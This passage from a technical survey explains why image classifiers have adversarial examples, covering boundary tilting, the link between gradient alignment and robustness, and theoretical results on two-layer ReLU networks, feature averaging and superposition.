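$$\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2\cos\theta.$$

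Distances for misclassified images count as negative. The formula holds for any two classes, whatever the shape of their distributions. But the average distance can hide an imbalance, because it stays the same when the boundary moves towards one class.

### Tilting the boundary

High accuracy does not guarantee a small deviation angle. Let the class means lie at $+1$ and $-1$ along $b$, and let $z$ be a direction perpendicular to $b$ in which the data do not vary at all, so that every image has $z$-coordinate 0. Take a classifier with weights

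$$w=\cos(t)\,b+\sin(t)\,z$$

and no constant term. The score of an image with coordinate $x_b$ along $b$ is $x_b\cos t$, because the $z$ part of the weights multiplies zero. For any tilt $t$ below 90°, the factor $\cos t$ is positive, so every image keeps its label and the accuracy never changes. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is $\cos t$, and so is the cosine between $w$ and $b$.

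| Tilt $t$ | Cosine with $b$ | Distance from a class mean to the boundary | Part of that distance along $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |

The last column shows how far the shortest perturbation moves an image along the direction that separates the classes. At 89°, the perturbation is about 57 times shorter than at 0°, and almost all of it points along $z$, a direction in which the images do not vary. In this example, $\cos t$ is also the share of the weight vector that lies in the data's subspace, so the class-mean measure and the tangent-space measure agree.

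Real data rarely have exactly zero variance in a direction, but a very small variance has almost the same effect. For Gaussian data centred on the boundary, with variance 1 along the original weight direction and $10^{-6}$ along $z$, Tanay and Griffin calculate that increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. By the same formula, going from 0° to 89° would change 1.8%. So if the data have directions of low variance, an accurate classifier almost always has a counterpart with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images but far stronger adversarial examples.

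The construction can also work on neural networks. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tilted the first layer of a network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and reduced the median length of adversarial perturbations from 1.5 to 0.067 while test accuracy stayed at 92.0%.

### Images with a black or white half

Tanay and Griffin built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes, on 5,000 images from each class. It separated new images perfectly. Its weights were near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right, matching those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

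Moving a black-half image along these weights turns its right half grey at the decision boundary and then white, which makes it a genuine member of the other class. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels, or an $\ell_2$ length of about 35. This example contradicts a literal reading of the linear explanation, in which linearity and many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples.

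They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, still labelled as one class or the other. No classifier can do better than chance on those images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. An SVM allowed to misclassify some training images had a deviation angle of about 3°, and its perturbations still changed the shade of the right half. An SVM required to classify every training image correctly did so, but its deviation angle was about 87°, a cosine of 0.05. Its perturbations were barely visible, with fine-grained patterns that Tanay and Griffin could not interpret.

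Both classifiers are linear and were trained on the same images. The second fitted the noise images by using accidental differences between them, which lie in directions unrelated to black and white halves. In this case, a low cosine with the mean difference does go with an uninterpretable appearance.

### Regularisation and handwritten digits

The same trade-off appears on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to tell 3s from 7s with seven values of the parameter $C$, which sets how heavily training mistakes count. A low $C$ means strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

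At $C=10^{-5}$, the deviation angle was about 4°, and the weights looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. At $C=10$, the angle was about 83° and the weights looked like noise, although the cosine of 0.125 was still 3.5 times the chance level for 784 pixels. The test error was lowest in the middle of the range, at $C=10^{-2}$. The angle grew almost linearly with $\log C$, which puts this classifier at roughly 45° and a cosine of about 0.7. The most accurate classifier was therefore well aligned, though less so than those with smaller $C$.

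To see how the weights were spread across directions, Tanay and Griffin removed the part along $b$ and split the rest into 27 groups of 29 principal components, ordered by variance. With $C$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, high-variance directions dominated. From $C=10^{-1}$ upwards, low-variance directions became more important, training error approached zero and test error rose. The weights never tilted along directions with no variance, because such directions can't help fit a training image. Overfitting alone would therefore not produce the zero-variance example above, which shows what tilting can do without affecting accuracy.

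The experiment also shows that the appearance of the weights doesn't depend on the angle alone. The moderately tilted weights already pointed away from the mean difference but were still smooth, and only the strongly tilted ones looked like noise. The angle and the fineness of the pattern changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects on what a viewer recognises.

Tanay and Griffin's follow-up explains why regularisation controls the angle. An image's score is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector $w$, which no longer has unit length. If $d$ is the signed distance, positive when the image is classified correctly, then the hinge loss, which an SVM minimises, is $\max(1-\|w\|_2\,d,\,0)$.

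- When $\|w\|_2$ is small, nearly every image has a loss of $1-\|w\|_2\,d$. The average loss falls as the mean distance rises, so training favours a deviation angle of 0.
- When $\|w\|_2$ is large, the loss is close to zero for correctly classified images and to $\|w\|_2\,|d|$ for the others. Training then reduces the mistakes, and tilting the boundary is a way to do that.

They tested this on every pair of MNIST digits, using 3,000 training images per class and 81 levels of regularisation per pair. The boundary tilted more for classes that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, than for easy ones, such as 0s and 1s. When regularisation was very strong, training hardly adjusted the constant term of the score, because the mean distance does not depend on it. With 1s and 8s, this left the boundary so badly placed that both training and test errors were very high.

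Regularisation has this effect only if it acts on pixel values. Tanay and Griffin repeated the 3-versus-7 test after two common preprocessing steps and converted the weights back to pixels. Normalising each pixel separately gave a test error of 1.2% and a deviation angle of about 86°. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, gave an error of 1.5% and an angle of 90° to the precision they report. Both steps greatly increase the variation along directions in which the images barely vary, so the penalty no longer discourages the classifier from using those directions.

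The whitened classifier's adversarial perturbations had a length of about $10^{-18}$, so any disturbance, even a random one, could change its label. The length was this small partly because of numerical error, since whitening also enlarged components whose variance should have been zero, which a minimum-variance threshold would have prevented. The normalised classifier is more informative, because it was more accurate than the unprocessed ones and had almost no alignment with the class means.

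For neural networks, the scaling argument holds only locally. A network's score near an image is approximately the length of its gradient times the distance to the boundary, so shrinking the gradient makes the loss depend on all the training images, as in the linear case. But the boundary bends and the gradient differs between regions, so no single angle determines the mean distance. In the 2018 follow-up, Tanay and Griffin compared two small convolutional networks for digits. The one with stronger weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other, and its adversarial perturbations were longer and looked more meaningful to them. They found that weight decay helped less as networks became more non-linear.

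### The dispute over 3s and 7s

Tanay and Griffin disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about the role of dimension and about what the linear weights look like.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, in high dimensions, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score is also a sum over the pixels. If the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same, the ratio of the change to the original score stays constant as the number of pixels grows.

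They tested this by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels through interpolation and adding slight noise. The number of pixels rose about 50-fold, but the SVM's error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Changing the label of 99% of the digits required $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the perturbations were equally visible.

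This refutes the claim that more pixels necessarily make adversarial examples worse, but dimension could still matter. Interpolated pixels repeat the class differences of their neighbours, whereas pixels with little information about the class could, for example, add the low-variance directions that tilting depends on.

The two groups disagree about appearance partly because they described different images. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing the signs of the weights when they called the perturbation for 3s and 7s hard to recognise. Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves, which give the best $\ell_2$ perturbation, and saw something close to an average 3 minus an average 7. They placed the weights of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression beside those of their own SVMs and found the same resemblance.

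Keeping only the sign of each weight removes much of what makes the picture legible, because a pixel near the edge with a weight of almost zero changes as much as a pixel in the middle of a stroke. So both descriptions can be right, although neither group asked independent viewers. Tanay and Griffin also point out that the perturbations are large and smooth for linear digit classifiers, but tiny and fine-grained for a deep network trained on photographs. They conclude that the first kind doesn't explain the second, and suggest, without testing it, that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting caused by overfitting.

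### Robustness under a limit per pixel

The cosine determines the mean distance only if distance means $\ell_2$ length. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the score of a linear classifier can change by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The mean distance to the boundary is then

$$\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{2\,\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the class means differ by (4, 3). Weights of (4, 3) have a cosine of 1 with the mean difference and give a mean $\ell_\infty$ distance of 25/14, or about 1.79. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.8, but the mean distance rises to 2. The mean $\ell_\infty$ distance is largest when all the weight is on the pixel where the classes differ most. Greater robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks can therefore come with lower alignment, even in a linear classifier.

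Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial training of logistic regression resembles a penalty on $\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study a variant of adversarial training with small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and prove that, as the training set and the network grow, it selects an optimal classifier whose gradient has a small average $\ell_1$ norm, balanced against a measure of the network's complexity. In the linear case, the quantity to minimise is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay relative to the adversarial term.

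A sparse gradient highlights few pixels, so it may look cleaner even if it points no closer to the mean difference. Lunk and colleagues found that training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks made the gradients of deep networks sparser, while training with $\ell_2$ attacks or weight decay did not. Sparsity can therefore explain some of the change in appearance after $\ell_\infty$ training, but not why networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks also have recognisable gradients.

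### Alignment with the image itself

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, by Etmann and colleagues, replaces the class means with the image being classified. Let the score be $\Psi(x)=w\cdot x$, with no constant term, and let its sign decide the class. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to cancel the score $w\cdot x$. The shortest one that does so is parallel to $w$, and its length is

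$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the image and the gradient. The robustness $\rho(x)$ at an image is therefore equal to the alignment $\alpha(x)$ defined earlier. Unlike the deviation-angle formula, this one holds for every single image, and it needs no average over a class.

The equality depends on the missing constant. With a score of $w\cdot x+w_0$, the robustness is $|w\cdot x+w_0|/\|w\|_2$, and alignment gives only the bound

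$$\rho(x)\le\alpha(x)+\frac{|w_0|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This makes a large difference for the images with a black or white half. Take weights of 1 on the 5,000 right-hand pixels and 0 elsewhere, with $w_0=-2500$. Every image lies about 35 from the boundary, but the alignment is about 71 for images with a white half and 0 for images with a black half, whose inner product with the weights is 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value removes the constant and makes alignment equal robustness, about 35, for both classes. The perturbation is the same in both representations and looks equally meaningful.

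### The bound for ReLU networks

A network with several classes has a boundary with each competing class. Let $\Psi^i$ be the logit of the predicted class $i$ at the image $x$, and let $f_j=\Psi^i-\Psi^j$ be its lead over the logit of another class $j$. Etmann and colleagues treat all logits as linear near $x$ and define the linearised robustness as the distance to the nearest boundary under that assumption:

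$$\tilde\rho(x)=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

Let $f$ be the lead over the competitor that gives the minimum, and let $g^\dagger=\nabla f(x)$. The binarised alignment is

$$\alpha^\dagger(x)=\frac{|x\cdot g^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}.$$

The two kinds of alignment can differ. For example, fur might raise the logit for "cat" and so appear in $\nabla\Psi^i(x)$, which the ordinary alignment uses. But if the closest competing class is "dog", fur could raise both logits equally and so not appear in $g^\dagger$.

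Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Without biases, the constants added inside each layer, doubling the image doubles every logit. More generally, the logit difference $f$ satisfies $f(ax)=a f(x)$ for every positive $a$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a=1$ gives

$$x\cdot\nabla f(x)=f(x),$$

so $\tilde\rho(x)=\alpha^\dagger(x)$ exactly. The network can be highly non-linear otherwise. Linearity is necessary only for the next step, from $\tilde\rho(x)$ to the true distance $\rho(x)$, which is exact if the logits are linear all the way out to the boundary.

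Biases add a term. Etmann and colleagues show that the logit difference of a ReLU network is

$$f(x)=x\cdot g^\dagger+\beta^\dagger,$$

where $\beta^\dagger$ collects the contribution of all the biases. It is constant within each region where the network is linear, but differs between regions. Dividing by $\|g^\dagger\|_2$ and applying the triangle inequality gives

$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha^\dagger(x)+\frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}.$$

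Replacing the binarised alignment with the ordinary one adds a term for the angle between the two gradients:

$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha(x)+\|x\|_2\,\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}-\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right\|_2+\frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2},$$

with $g=\nabla\Psi^i(x)$. If the gradients point the same way, the angle term is 0. If they are perpendicular, it is $\sqrt2\,\|x\|_2$, which is larger than the alignment can ever be, and the bound is then useless. Another version of the bound absorbs the bias term by moving the image a short way along $g^\dagger$ and measuring the alignment there, but it needs the gradient to keep roughly the same direction.

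If the error terms are small, these upper bounds limit how robust a poorly aligned network can be. They don't show that a well-aligned network is robust, although *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) cites the first bound as motivation for training networks towards aligned gradients. For example, if $x\cdot g^\dagger$ is large and positive and $\beta^\dagger$ nearly cancels it, the alignment is high but the image lies close to the boundary.

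### Tests on digits and photographs

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks of varying robustness. They used double backpropagation, which adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$ to the training loss, penalising a loss that changes quickly with the input. Raising $\lambda$ makes a network more robust without adversarial training. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST, with $\lambda$ from 10 to 180,000. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven values of $\lambda$ from $10^4$ to $10^7$.

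For each network, they created 1,000 adversarial examples from validation images. They estimated the distance to the boundary with three $\ell_2$ attacks, namely a search along the loss gradient, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The linearised robustness correlated closely with the Carlini–Wagner distances on both datasets, so the linear approximation worked well even for ResNet-50.

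On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, seemingly faster than proportionally, whichever robustness estimate Etmann and colleagues used. The networks also came closer to the bias-free case, with the binarised alignment growing from less than 0.55 to almost 0.85 of the right-hand side of the first bound. They conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, which strengthens the link between robustness and alignment as well as increasing both.

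On MNIST, alignment also rose at first but then levelled off. In the less robust networks, $x\cdot g^\dagger$ accounted for nearly all of the logit difference. At a median linearised robustness of about 2.4, its size fell sharply to less than half that of the logit difference, and the bias term became the larger part. Alignment stopped growing at about the same point, which the bound allows because robustness can keep rising through the bias term without alignment increasing.

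In an MNIST network, an image's alignment predicted its linearised robustness well. In the ImageNet networks, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between the two across images, at any level of network robustness. More robust ResNet-50s had higher median alignment, but within each network, images with higher alignment did not tend to be farther from the boundary.

They explain the rise in median alignment on ImageNet statistically. In the ImageNet network they examined, the signed inner product between the image and the normalised gradient had a median near 0. Alignment is the absolute value of this product, so its median measures how widely the products spread around 0. The rise therefore means that the products grew in magnitude, with about as many gradients pointing against their image as along it. Smoother gradients could produce the same rise, because most of the variation in photographs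 is smooth too. The experiment does not control for this.

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because of the problems with black backgrounds and with how pixel values are encoded. They still expect the two to rise together when the gradient reproduces the image in the regions that distinguish its class, and their example ImageNet gradients fit this. Their experiments support a link between robustness and alignment, mainly as an average over many images, but they varied robustness through only one training penalty. They did not ask viewers what they recognised, so the link between alignment and recognition remains a hypothesis.

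## Theory and toy models of trained networks

The input gradient of a neural network changes from image to image, so no single angle describes the whole classifier. For networks with one hidden layer, however, mathematicians can sometimes prove what weights training produces, and those weights determine the direction of adversarial perturbations. The direction they find depends on what they assume about the data. If the images lie in a flat subspace, a short perturbation can be exactly perpendicular to it, whereas for images in well-separated clusters, one can point exactly along the difference between the class means.

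### Images in a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the simplest possible data manifold, a flat subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space. It has $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ perpendicular directions in which the images do not vary at all. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons and the output

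$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

whose sign gives the class. The output weights $u_i$ are $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random and never change, so only the vectors $w_i$ learn. Their entries start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice.

Gradient descent moves each $w_i$ against the derivative of the loss. For training images $x_j$ with labels $y_j=\pm1$, the chain rule gives

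$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\sum_j L\big(y_jN(x_j)\big)=\sum_{j:\;w_i\cdot x_j>0}L'\big(y_jN(x_j)\big)\,y_j\,u_i\;x_j.$$

The coefficient of $x_j$ is a single number, so each update is a weighted sum of training images. All the images lie in $P$, so the update does too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. The simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. Its value is always 0, which makes every update to its weights 0, so they never change.

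The frozen parts have no effect on ordinary images, because $\hat w_i\cdot x=0$ for every $x$ in $P$. But they do appear in the gradient. At an image $x_0$, the gradient is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the $k$ active neurons, those with a positive input. Its perpendicular part is the sum of the $u_i\hat w_i$. Each $\hat w_i$ has $\ell$ random coordinates with variance $1/d$, each $u_i^2$ is $1/m$, and the frozen parts are independent of which neurons are active. The sum therefore has a variance of $k/(md)$ per coordinate and a length of about

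$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{m\,d}}.$$

For a two-layer ReLU network trained on data in a linear subspace, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has an estimated length of $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$, where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, $d$ is the input dimension and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this estimate with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. For MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components, $d=784$ and $\ell=752$, so the estimate is 0.69 if half of the neurons are active. The perpendicular gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

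A large gradient does not guarantee a short adversarial perturbation, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation from all the neurons, active or not:

$$z=y_0\,\alpha\Big(\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i-\sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the sign of $N(x_0)$ and $\alpha>0$ sets the length. If the output is positive, $z$ raises the input of the neurons with negative output weights and lowers the input of the others. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each $\hat w_i$ has an inner product of about $\ell/d$ with itself, while its inner products with all the other frozen parts add up to only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. The perturbation flips the label with high probability, and its length is at most

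$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to $y_0$. Only the length depends on the image. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every image in $P$, which makes the perturbation universal.

If pixel values have a typical size of 1, an image has a length of about $\sqrt d$. Training nearly stops once the outputs reach the order of $\log^2 d$, because the loss is then almost flat. For the images with the smallest outputs, the perturbation therefore grows only like a power of $\log d$, provided that $\ell/d$ and $k'/m$ do not shrink, so it becomes shorter relative to the image as $d$ increases. But the theorem is of little use for images of ordinary size, because it requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most three neurons for the reduced MNIST digits. Melamed and colleagues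 attribute this condition to their proof technique.

Since $z$ is perpendicular to $P$, its cosine with every image, every principal component and every difference of class means is exactly 0. It is also a combination of random vectors, so it would look like static if scaled up for display. The low alignment and the noisy appearance here both come from the initial weights.

Tanay and Griffin saw boundary tilting in linear classifiers, but their SVMs never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance. A network, however, starts with random weights in those directions, and ordinary training never removes them.

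### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

One way to reduce the frozen parts is to start training with smaller weights. If the initial entries have standard deviation $\beta$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. With $\beta=1/(d\sqrt2)$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt d$, this bound is at most $1/\sqrt d$. An image with an output of about 1 would then need a perpendicular step of about $\sqrt d$, which is comparable to the length of the image.

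The alternative is $\ell_2$ regularisation, also called weight decay, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_i\|w_i\|_2^2$ to the loss. With a step size of $\eta$, each update now also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. Inside $P$, the training images keep replenishing the weights. Outside $P$ nothing does, so after $T$ steps

$$\hat w_i^{(T)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\hat w_i^{(0)}.$$

For $d=784$, the frozen parts have to shrink about 40-fold to meet the same bound of $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta\lambda=10^{-4}$, this takes about 37,000 steps.

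Melamed and colleagues varied the size of the first layer's initial weights in three-layer networks. They used MNIST reduced to 32 principal components and random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks confined to directions perpendicular to the data subspace, both of which needed longer perturbations. The perturbation length hardly changed for attacks confined to the data subspace.

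Real images satisfy the assumption only roughly. Melamed and colleagues find that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of the 3,072 principal components for CIFAR-10 and in 153 of 784 for MNIST. The other components account for the remaining 5%, so the weights in those directions would change slowly instead of staying fixed. Curvature is a more serious problem, because a curved manifold with few dimensions can still extend into every direction of the input space. A weighted sum of images can then change any part of the weights. Melamed and colleagues leave open which curved manifolds still give short perturbations perpendicular to the tangent space.

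### Clusters with nearly uncorrelated means

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, assume that the data form clusters. Each image belongs to one of $k$ clusters. Cluster $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a single label $y_j=\pm1$, and its images scatter around the mean with variance $\sigma^2\le1$ in every direction. The cluster means must be nearly perpendicular:

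$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

Without the scatter, this condition limits the cosine between any two cluster means to about $1/(10k)$. The scatter makes the condition much stricter. With as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 and perpendicular means, up to nine clusters satisfy it if $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, which gives clusters of radius 1 whose means have length 55. With $\sigma=1$, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. Photographs in raw pixel values fail the condition even without scatter, because their common grey component gives unrelated pictures a cosine of around 0.8.

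The proof uses an earlier theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky instead of following the path of training. The theorem covers training that continues, with infinitesimally small steps, after a network has classified every training image correctly. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction settles. In this limit, the network satisfies the first-order conditions (the KKT conditions) for having the smallest weights that give every training image an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Under these conditions, each neuron's weights are again a weighted sum of training images.

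The apparent conflict with the frozen random weights of Melamed and colleagues arises because the two results describe different stages of training. The frozen parts keep their size while the other weights grow, so the frozen share tends to zero. This convergence can be very slow, so a network trained for a realistic time may still have a sizeable random part.

Frei and colleagues build a robust network for such data, with one neuron for each cluster. Neuron $j$ has weights $4\mu_j/d$, bias $-2$ and output weight $y_j$. At the centre of cluster $j$, its input is $4-2=2$, while all other neurons have inputs close to $-2$ and are inactive. The gradient there has length $4/\sqrt d$, so the output reaches zero after a step of length $\sqrt d/2$. For images scattered around the centre, they prove that changing the label almost always takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. Since the clusters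 lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, no classifier can be more robust than this by more than a constant factor.

Training leads to a different network. Suppose that each label belongs to at least a fraction $c$ of the clusters. Then, with high probability, there is one vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\mu_j,\qquad \|z\|_2\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}}\right),$$

with $\eta>0$, such that subtracting $yz$ from a new image with label $y$ changes the label for almost all images. The factor $\eta$ only sets the length. The direction depends on the cluster means alone, so it works for every image and for every network that training can converge to, whatever its width. With about $\sqrt d$ clusters and $c$ fixed, the perturbation grows roughly like $d^{1/4}$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for the robust network. Yet the trained network classifies unperturbed images almost perfectly, provided that there are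 at least $k\ln^2 d$ training images.

A linear classifier shows why one direction is enough. Take the weights $w=\frac1d\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ and perpendicular means. At the centre of cluster $j$, the score is $y_j$. Now add the perturbation

$$\delta=-\frac{y_j}{k}\sum_q y_q\mu_q.$$

The perturbation $\delta$ removes only $1/k$ of the image's own cluster mean, but it also changes the image along the other $k-1$ means. Each of these $k$ changes moves the score $1/k$ of the way to zero. The length of $\delta$ is $\sqrt{d/k}$, so it shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks, although non-linear, are also sensitive to all $k$ cluster means at once. The robust network responds only to the cluster that the image belongs to.

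If half of the clusters belong to each class, the difference of the class means is

$$\mu_+-\mu_-=\frac2k\sum_q y_q\mu_q,$$

which is parallel to the perturbation. Their cosine is therefore 1 in absolute value. By the deviation-angle formula, no linear classifier has a larger mean distance to the boundary than this one, but that distance is only $\sqrt{d/k}$. Averaging many perpendicular vectors gives a short one, so the class means lie close together even though the clusters are far apart. Perfect alignment with the class means can thus go with poor robustness.

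### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, work out what the individual neurons learn on similar data. Their cluster means are exactly perpendicular, the output weights are fixed at $+1/m$ for half of the neurons and $-1/m$ for the other half, and the initial weights are very small. They prove that after enough steps of gradient descent, every neuron with a positive output weight satisfies

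$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|_2^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is a positive number that all neurons share. The neurons with negative output weights do the same for the negative clusters. All of them therefore store an average of cluster means, and none represents a single cluster. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the averages reduces the network's accuracy almost to zero.

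Training with only two labels does not distinguish between clusters of the same class. With small random weights and scattered data, a positive neuron at first responds to some images from every cluster. Training then moves its weights towards the means of the positively labelled images and away from those of the negatively labelled ones. Once the neuron responds to all positive clusters and no negative ones, it classifies correctly, and specialising in one cluster would barely reduce the loss.

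The theorem applies after a finite number of steps, unlike the limit that Frei and colleagues study, but it requires the number of dimensions to be at least of order $k^{10}$ and the number of training images to be at least of order $k^7$. These conditions seem stricter than necessary, because Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 images.

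Li and colleagues also prove that finer labels can restore robustness. If the network learns to identify each image's cluster, every neuron aligns with a single cluster mean. Summing the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Robustness also depends on which solution gradient descent finds, because other networks can fit the finer labels without being robust. They construct one whose $j$-th output uses $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all means in its class. It identifies the clusters with almost no loss, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still change its two-class prediction.

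In a test on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, with a small two-layer network like the one in the theory. They trained only this new part, using either all ten labels or two labels, one for the first five classes and one for the last five. Then they computed the cosine between each weight vector and the average activation for each class.

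With two labels, a weight vector had similar cosines with all five classes that shared its label and lower cosines with the other five. With ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with one class. For comparison, the average of five perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, with each of them.

These data directions are averages of activations inside the network, not of images, and the ResNet18 had learned to separate all ten classes before the experiment began. The result therefore shows that feature averaging can occur in the last layers of an image classifier, but it does not show that perturbations in pixel space point along the mean images.

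Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18s from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either two labels or ten. The two-label task on MNIST was to tell odd digits from even ones, and on CIFAR-10 they merged the classes as before. To compare the networks on the same task, they turned each ten-label network into a two-class one by subtracting the summed logits of one group of classes from those of the other. The networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy on both datasets under $\ell_2$ PGD attacks of increasing size. This agrees with the theory, though ten labels may change a deep network in other ways.

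### More features than dimensions

Besides averaging features, a network can combine them when a layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. ResNet18, for example, computes the 1,000 logits for ImageNet from only 512 numbers. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are not perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which is called interference.

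Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study a linear network that compresses its inputs into $m$ numbers with a matrix $W_e$ and then computes $k>m$ logits from them. If $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for raising the logit of class $t$ over that of class $s$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

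This is again the best perturbation of a linear score, here a difference of logits. In the trained networks, class $c$ has roughly the same direction $v_c$ in the compression and in the output weights. The change to the input of class $i$ is then proportional to $v_i\cdot(v_t-v_s)$. If all the directions are perpendicular, only the inputs of $s$ and $t$ change. Otherwise, the perturbation also changes the inputs of other classes.

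In a two-dimensional example with five classes, the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart. Each class has one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct label is the class with the largest input.

| Class | Original input | Best direction for raising class 2 over class 1 | Input at the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
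| 3 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −1.12 | 0.14 |

In the last column, class 1 still has by far the largest input, but the network's logits for classes 1 and 2 are equal. The perturbation changes the inputs for classes 3 and 5 the most, and these two changes account for 72% of its squared length. The perturbation has length 0.26, while a direct change that makes inputs 1 and 2 equal has length 0.49. The cosine between the two is 0.53.

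Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind and measured the cosine similarity between successful PGD attacks and the directions predicted by the formula. The mean cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The mean for random directions was 0.00.

The signs cancel in that baseline, and its root-mean-square value is 0.41 if each of the 6 classes has a single input. More importantly, the network is linear, so the predicted perturbation is the gradient of a difference between two logits. A good attack would follow that gradient even without superposition. The cosines confirm that PGD finds the optimum, but they don't show that interference makes the network vulnerable.

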